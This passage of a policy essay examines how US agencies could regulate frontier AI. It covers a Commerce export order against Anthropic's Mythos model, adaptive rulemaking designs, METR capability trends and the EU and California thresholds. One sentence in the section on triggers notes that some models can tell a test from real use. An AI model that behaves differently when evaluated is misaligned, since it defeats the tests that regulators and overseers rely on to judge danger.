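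The order also applied only to Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Some critics saw it as part of a campaign against the company that began with the Pentagon's designation. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) covers the August ruling against other Pentagon measures, but that ruling is little evidence of Lutnick's motives because it concerned another department. The quick settlement counts against simple revenge as an explanation, and so does the complaint's origin with one of Anthropic's own investors. But Commerce has not published its reasons, so nobody can show that it treated the company fairly, either.

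The broadest objection is that the order created a licensing system that Congress never voted for. The Center for American Progress makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The center, a left-leaning think tank, opposes the administration on many issues but accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It points out that two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, then released it more widely in July once the administration had approved.

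OpenAI might have agreed without the threat, since it already shared models with the government. Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said developers had now seen the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models, S&P Global reports. He was presenting the June order as a reason to join a voluntary programme.

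"Licensing" is still an imperfect description. No law requires a developer to apply before releasing a model, and Commerce would have to send another letter on the same doubtful legal basis to stop one that refused to apply. But the threat of a letter works much like guidance, which companies follow because of what an agency might do later. Developers also lack the protections of an ordinary licensing system, in which an applicant knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons and can appeal.

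### Bills in Congress

Several of the order's critics, and Anthropic, want the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power, based on third-party assessments and with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic has an interest here too, because a statute that applied equally to all developers would bind its rivals.

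The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps give Congress a way to override the decision. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

The Remote Access Security Act addresses a narrower question. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which would settle much of the dispute over whether answering a prompt is a release. It would not by itself establish when a model is dangerous enough to control. Unless Congress also changed the exemption in section 4821, Commerce could still impose a licence requirement by private letter, without public comment or a duty to defend its reasoning in court.

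## Adaptive regulation: rules designed to change with the evidence

The Commerce Department could reverse its order on Anthropic's models in 18 days because it had skipped the public procedure that makes an ordinary rule slow to change. Adaptive regulation is meant to make rules easier to change while keeping that procedure. The agency assumes it has got some things wrong in the rule, so it decides in advance what to measure, when to review the results and how the rule may change.

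### Planned revision

The idea's main advocates include the economist Lori Bennear and the law professor Jonathan Wiener, both at Duke University. According to *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), a paper that proposes a similar procedure, their 2019 essay *Built to Learn* argued that agencies should build data collection, review and revision into the original rule. An agency can revise any rule later if it has the time, but if it never planned to, it may find that nobody collected the data it needs. *Evidence-First Regulation* cites a study of 13 EPA regulations which found that companies had complied with nearly 70 per cent of them in a different way than expected.

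An adaptive rule can change at the agency's discretion or automatically. In a discretionary design, the agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to act, as EPA does with its air quality standards every five years. In an automatic design, the rule contains a formula, so a measurement changes what companies must do without a new agency decision. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had such a formula, which would have raised its licensing threshold as open-weight models improved.

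Discretion lets officials respond to something no one foresaw, but only if they choose to, and EPA's industrial standards show that they often don't. A formula spares the agency a second political fight, but it can handle only the kind of change its designers expected, and it gives companies a reason to influence the measurement it relies on.

Presidents have repeatedly ordered reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) attributes this partly to a mismatch between the goals of review and the institutions that carry it out. The goal may be to determine whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to draw more general lessons for regulators. An agency is well placed to improve its own rule but has little reason to declare it obsolete.

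### What an agency can do without a new statute

Scheduled review is the easiest design to adopt. A 1993 executive order already directs agencies to review significant rules periodically. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes that an agency publish a plan with each rule, separating what it can estimate now, what it can learn only by observing the rule in effect, and what depends on value judgements. The plan would set review dates, but the reviews would not oblige the agency to change anything.

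Outsiders can usually do little if the agency skips a review. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific step, and it counted an agency's own binding rules as law. A review date in the text of a rule is therefore easier to enforce than a promise in the accompanying explanation. A court could order the review but not its result, and any change to the rule would normally need notice and comment.

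An agency can also give a rule an expiry date. The rule then lapses without further procedure, because the public could comment on the date at the start. Anyone who wants to keep the rule must get the agency to renew it, so the rule ends if the agency delays, whereas delay would normally keep it in force. Expiry can't tighten a requirement, though, only remove it. A company facing an expensive requirement may also put off buying equipment in the hope that the rule will lapse first.

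*Experimental Rules* (Gubler, 2014) describes rules that expire automatically and that agencies design to produce data for choosing a permanent policy. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, began a test like this in 2005. It had long restricted short selling, a bet that a share price will fall, when prices were dropping. It lifted the restriction for about a third of the 3,000 largest companies, compared their shares with the rest, and abolished the restriction in 2007. After the financial crisis it brought back a milder version. The experiment had taken place in fairly calm markets, which are a poor guide to how markets behave in a panic.

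Gubler finds that agencies rarely write such rules. Interest groups gain less from a temporary rule than from a permanent one, and an experiment may cost more to set up. Gubler therefore wants courts to defer more to a rule during its experimental phase, partly so that a rule they might otherwise strike down lasts long enough to produce data. Since *Loper Bright*, judges could do this when reviewing an agency's evidence and reasoning, but not when interpreting its statute.

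The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed the subject in its recommendation *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017). In an outline for the recommendation, ACUS noted that a statute must authorise any regulatory experiment, and that whether a particular statute does so depends heavily on the circumstances. *Rigorous Policy Pilots*, by contrast, treats well-designed pilots as presumptively legal. Still, a controlled test treats similar companies differently, so a company in the stricter group may well sue.

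If its statute allows, an agency can also learn by granting a conditional exemption, as NHTSA did for Zoox's robotaxi. But an exemption is useful only where a rule already forbids something. No federal rule generally forbids releasing a frontier AI model, so developers have little to be exempted from.

Finally, an agency can write a rule with a trigger, a condition that brings a further requirement into effect once it is met. The agency takes comments on the condition and the requirement together. The later step needs no second rulemaking, though a company can usually dispute the measurement used to decide whether the condition has been met. Blais and Wagner's proposal for pollution limits that tighten on a schedule works the same way, with a date as the condition.

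Triggers are harder to write when they depend on a test or standard from an outside body. A federal rule that incorporates such a test or standard by reference covers only the approved edition, so the agency cannot simply require companies to pass the latest version.

None of these designs gives an agency more power than its statute does. EPA could not have saved the Clean Power Plan by postponing it until emissions passed some level, and the FDA needed Congress's permission to authorise software updates in advance.

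### A worked example

A calculation shows what an agency gains by adapting. Suppose a new technology has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, in which case it does $50 million of harm a year. A rule costs $12 million a year and prevents all the harm. The agency is planning for five years and will learn after the first whether the technology is dangerous. The table shows the expected cost, in millions of dollars, of six policies.

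| Policy | Sum | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never regulate | 0.2 × 50 × 5 | 50 |
| Permanent rule from the start | 12 × 5 | 60 |
| Wait a year, then regulate if the technology is dangerous | (0.2 × 50) + (0.2 × 12 × 4) | 19.6 |
| Wait, but industry blocks the rule half the time | (0.2 × 50) + 0.2 × (0.5 × 50 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 × 4) | 34.8 |
| Provisional rule that expires if the technology proves safe | 12 + (0.2 × 12 × 4) | 21.6 |
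| Provisional rule that stays half the time when it should expire | 12 + (0.2 × 12 × 4) + (0.8 × 0.5 × 12 × 4) | 40.8 |

Adapting cuts the cost by more than half compared with either never regulating or regulating permanently. It does better than both even if the adaptation fails half the time.

If industry never blocks action and a provisional rule always expires when it should, waiting is slightly cheaper than the rule, because the expected harm in the first year is $10 million and the rule costs $12 million. If the rule still always expires when it should, but industry has more than about a one in fifteen chance of blocking action, the provisional rule is better. If industry blocks action half the time, the provisional rule is better as long as it stays in force too long less than about a third of the time. The best choice therefore depends mostly on whether inaction or the rule is harder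 to reverse, which is more a political question than a scientific one.

The timing of the evidence matters as much as the politics. If the agency takes three years to learn the truth, waiting costs $34.8 million and the provisional rule costs $40.8 million, even if both work perfectly. These figures match the two failure cases because losing two of the last four years for certain costs as much as a 50 percent chance of losing all four. The calculation also assumes that the agency learns the truth whether or not the rule is in force, but a rule that keeps a technology off the market may prevent that evidence from emerging.

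The average costs also don't show the worst outcome. If the technology turns out to be dangerous, waiting costs $98 million, or $250 million if industry blocks the rule. The provisional rule never costs more than $60 million. An official responsible for preventing a catastrophe could reasonably choose the provisional rule even though it costs more on average.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

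In practice an agency may never learn the whole truth, and the company usually knows more than the agency. The MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model this situation in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). A company develops a technology that may be harmful, and nobody can undo the progress it makes. Both the company and the regulator learn along the way, but the company learns more and is more willing to take risks, perhaps because it does not bear all the harm or is racing a rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company learns.

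They find that the best policy is an adaptive sandbox. The company can expand without extra tax up to a hard limit, such as a number of users, and the regulator raises or lowers the limit as its own evidence changes. Below the limit, the company's caution is useful to the regulator, because if a company that tolerates more risk wants to stop, the regulator would want to stop too.

The hard limit guards against a problem that Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose again that a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any given year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous is still about 13 per cent. A company that accepts a 20 per cent risk would have kept expanding and grown more confident throughout, while a public that accepts only 5 per cent would still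 want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that a little learning can lead to worse outcomes than none, especially where harms are rare and extreme.

Governments had started about 100 sandboxes by 2023, but Koh and Sanguanmoo note that little is known about how well they work. Their model assumes a regulator who shares society's goals and can change the limit at will, so it leaves out the obstacles that matter most in American law. Congress caps the exemptions NHTSA can grant, and APHIS loses its authority over an engineered plant once it releases the plant from regulation.

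### Preparing to regulate

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, which George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center published in September 2026, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies in fields from climate to AI. Regular review suits technologies that start with little evidence and keep changing. The paper recommends other methods for two problems. Where a technology might have extreme effects, regulators should specify those effects and plan for them in scenarios beforehand, because waiting to learn from the effects themselves would be too dangerous. Where companies or the public may react to a rule, for example by designing around it as Nvidia did with its chips, regulators should prepare to cope with the harm as well as prevent it.

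Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) applies similar caution to advanced AI. They think governments are bad at predicting technology and that rules are hard to undo, so they oppose detailed regulation now. But they think building a competent regulator takes years, so the work has to start before anyone knows whether regulation will be necessary. Under their proposal, governments would require reports from developers, add audits later, protect whistleblowers and expand their own testing. Governments could also write rules that take effect only if a stated condition is met.

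Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost companies very little. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would let the government spend almost without limit, because they think even a small chance of improving the outcome would justify the money. But that argument would justify almost any programme, so it gives little help in choosing between programmes. A new agency may also run short of skilled staff before it runs short of money.

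In terms of the worked example, Winter and Bullock prefer to wait because they fear that a rule will outlast its purpose. Reporting duties would reduce the harm from waiting by bringing the evidence sooner, but they would not stop an entrenched industry from blocking a rule once the evidence arrived, as Wansley feared it would. A conditional rule might, if the agency adopted it early enough, but the agency would have to name the danger in advance, and Winter and Bullock doubt that governments can do that well. They also accept that flexible powers make accountability harder, and they suggest narrow delegations and close oversight. The June export order shows that the duty to give reasons matters too.

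### The case for stable general law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that most new technologies need no special rules because long-standing law on fraud, injury, contract and property applies to everyone, and judges extend it to new products case by case. Dickinson traces a pattern, from the printing press to comic books and chatbots, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. Those laws can suppress experiments and protect the largest companies, which are best placed to influence their wording. Dickinson thinks any legal change should be "rare, modest, and general".

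The risk of regulatory capture is a serious objection to adaptive rules in particular, because each planned revision is another chance to lobby, as the history of EPA's chemical testing rules suggests. Dickinson's point about ossification is a weaker objection, because it applies to fixed rules for particular technologies, and a rule with a trigger or an expiry date is meant to avoid that problem.

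General law works best when an injured person can show who caused the injury, which is rarely possible with lead from car exhaust or benzene at work. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay very large damages. Dickinson may well be right that existing law is enough for fraud or defamation committed with AI. His argument is weaker for a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

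### Obstacles in administrative law

Most experience with planned adaptation comes from managing rivers, forests and wildlife, where ecologists developed a version called adaptive management in the 1970s. Managers set goals, act, monitor the results, adjust and start again. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, argue that American administrative law expects an agency to make a decision once, whereas adaptive management requires it to keep adjusting the decision.

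They identify three obstacles. Each small adjustment can bring public comment and lawsuits, which already slow ordinary rulemaking, and a lawsuit disrupts the programme even if the agency wins. The agency also has to justify its original decision so thoroughly that it is reluctant to reopen it. Courts are often sympathetic to adaptive management in principle, but they do not accept a promise to adjust in place of evidence that the agency's plan will meet the statute's requirements.

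Congress and the courts have made an exception for the Federal Reserve, which adjusts interest rates without ordinary notice and comment or judicial review. In 1929 Judge Augustus Hand wrote that judges should not correct those rates because money markets can change by the hour, and "the disease would ordinarily be long over before a judicial diagnosis could be ...".

Craig and Ruhl want Congress to create a separate procedure for suitable programmes. The public could comment and sue when an agency set its goals, methods and monitoring plan. The agency could then make small adjustments on its own, publishing regular reports, until a fixed date when it had to start the process again. This division is sensible, but Craig and Ruhl think the procedure would suit only a minority of decisions, mainly projects that an agency runs itself. They expect a company's permit to contain its own terms for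 monitoring and for reopening the permit. The proposal would need considerable changes before it could govern AI developers.

Biber (2013), in *Adaptive Management and the Future of Environmental Law*, doubts that the benefits of adaptive management justify a general loosening of the law. In the ideal case, a forest manager deciding whether to remove dead trees after a fire can clear five burnt sites, leave five others alone and compare the regrowth. Many problems don't allow such a comparison, because there is only one Everglades and one Earth. When officials had to decide in the 1980s whether to take the last few California condors into captivity, they had too few birds for an experiment and no time to wait for results.

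Biber also questions whether agencies will do the monitoring, which is expensive, takes years, and may produce results that limit what they can do later. Some conditions also change faster than anyone can measure them. Bacteria levels at a beach can shift within minutes, but when Biber wrote, the standard tests took a day or two.

Agencies can also use the label for other purposes. Biber describes how the US Forest Service invoked adaptive management to defend planning rules that would have dropped the agency's duty to maintain viable wildlife populations and reduced public participation and court review. In Wyoming, the federal Bureau of Land Management said it had no authority to slow oil and gas development until monitoring results came in. An agency with an adaptive plan needs the power to pause activity, or the evidence may arrive after the decision has become irreversible.

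### Five doublings in one rulemaking

The speed of AI progress makes Biber's point about measurement especially relevant. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR, estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. An 18-month rulemaking is within the range of averages that the Yackees found. At METR's estimated rate, task length would double five times during such a rulemaking, a 32-fold increase.

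METR measures a task by how long it takes skilled people, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the best models would reach about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the time an agency finished a rule it proposed today. That would be about a 32-fold increase. The best model's time horizon has already grown by about that much since March 2025, when METR put it at about 50 minutes, although METR has since changed its tasks.

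The result is sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that different treatments of the human data changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Changes of up to 10 per cent would give an increase of between 23-fold and 47-fold over 18 months. The time horizons were less certain and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) noted in January that its original data showed a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the increase would be only sixfold.

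The time horizon covers mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in ordinary work, and that the gap between their performance there and the forecasts is widening.

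The measure also does not directly indicate danger. A model that can do a task 32 times as long is not 32 times as harmful, and a small improvement might be enough to make a particular attack possible. Regulators can draw the narrower conclusion that a rule tied to a particular test or level of ability may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

### Which designs suit frontier AI

Scheduled review would be too slow on its own. At the rate METR currently measures, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow tenfold before even a yearly review. There are too few companies for an experimental rule that compares groups of them, but an agency could run several testing methods on the same model and see which ones predicted later problems.

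An adaptive sandbox is more promising because developers already release some models in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos. An agency with the necessary authority could limit a model to a few organisations and allow more as evidence came in. This would work only while the developer controlled access, because nobody could restrict the model again once its weights were published.

Triggers are the only design that could keep pace without a new decision each time, but they need a measurement that stays valid. METR had to add longer tasks as models improved, and some models can tell a test from real use. If a permanent rule named one test, that test would soon measure the wrong thing. It would be safer for the statute to describe the dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help, and let an agency replace the test after a short comment period. The agency would have to explain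 each replacement publicly, at least in outline, because a secret test would repeat the problem with the June order.

Congress has not given any agency this power over frontier models. The European Union and California have both passed laws on these models, but the laws differ in how they are updated.

### Who can move the threshold

The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties. Article 51 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change the threshold and add other benchmarks and indicators when necessary to keep up with technology. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block such a change within a few months. An American statute could not give one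 chamber of Congress the same veto, because the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

The Commission can change the number but not the law's basic categories. The 2021 draft of the Act sorted AI systems by purpose, such as medical diagnosis or policing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could do many of these things, so lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models. This was fairly easy only because the Act had not yet passed. Winter and Bullock point to a similar problem in the final text, which regulates models rather than the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a modified model is a new one with its own duties.

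California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's Department of Technology must report each year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

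Winter and Bullock use an earlier California bill, SB 1047, to show the danger of fixing a definition in a statute. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency write and update the definition. After *Loper Bright*, this power is safest if Congress grants it expressly, for example by telling the agency in the statute to revise a threshold.

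California's approach is less risky than it looks because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An outdated threshold does less damage in a law that requires disclosure than in one that restricts products. The legislature also meets every year and has passed AI laws, so it could update the threshold.

The harder problem is that a single threshold can be too low and too high at the same time. Cheaper computing pushes more small developers above it, which is a reason to raise it, while more efficient training lets dangerous models stay below it, which is a reason to lower it. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by also letting the European Commission designate individual models below the threshold, using criteria such as their abilities and number of users. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change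 the definition.
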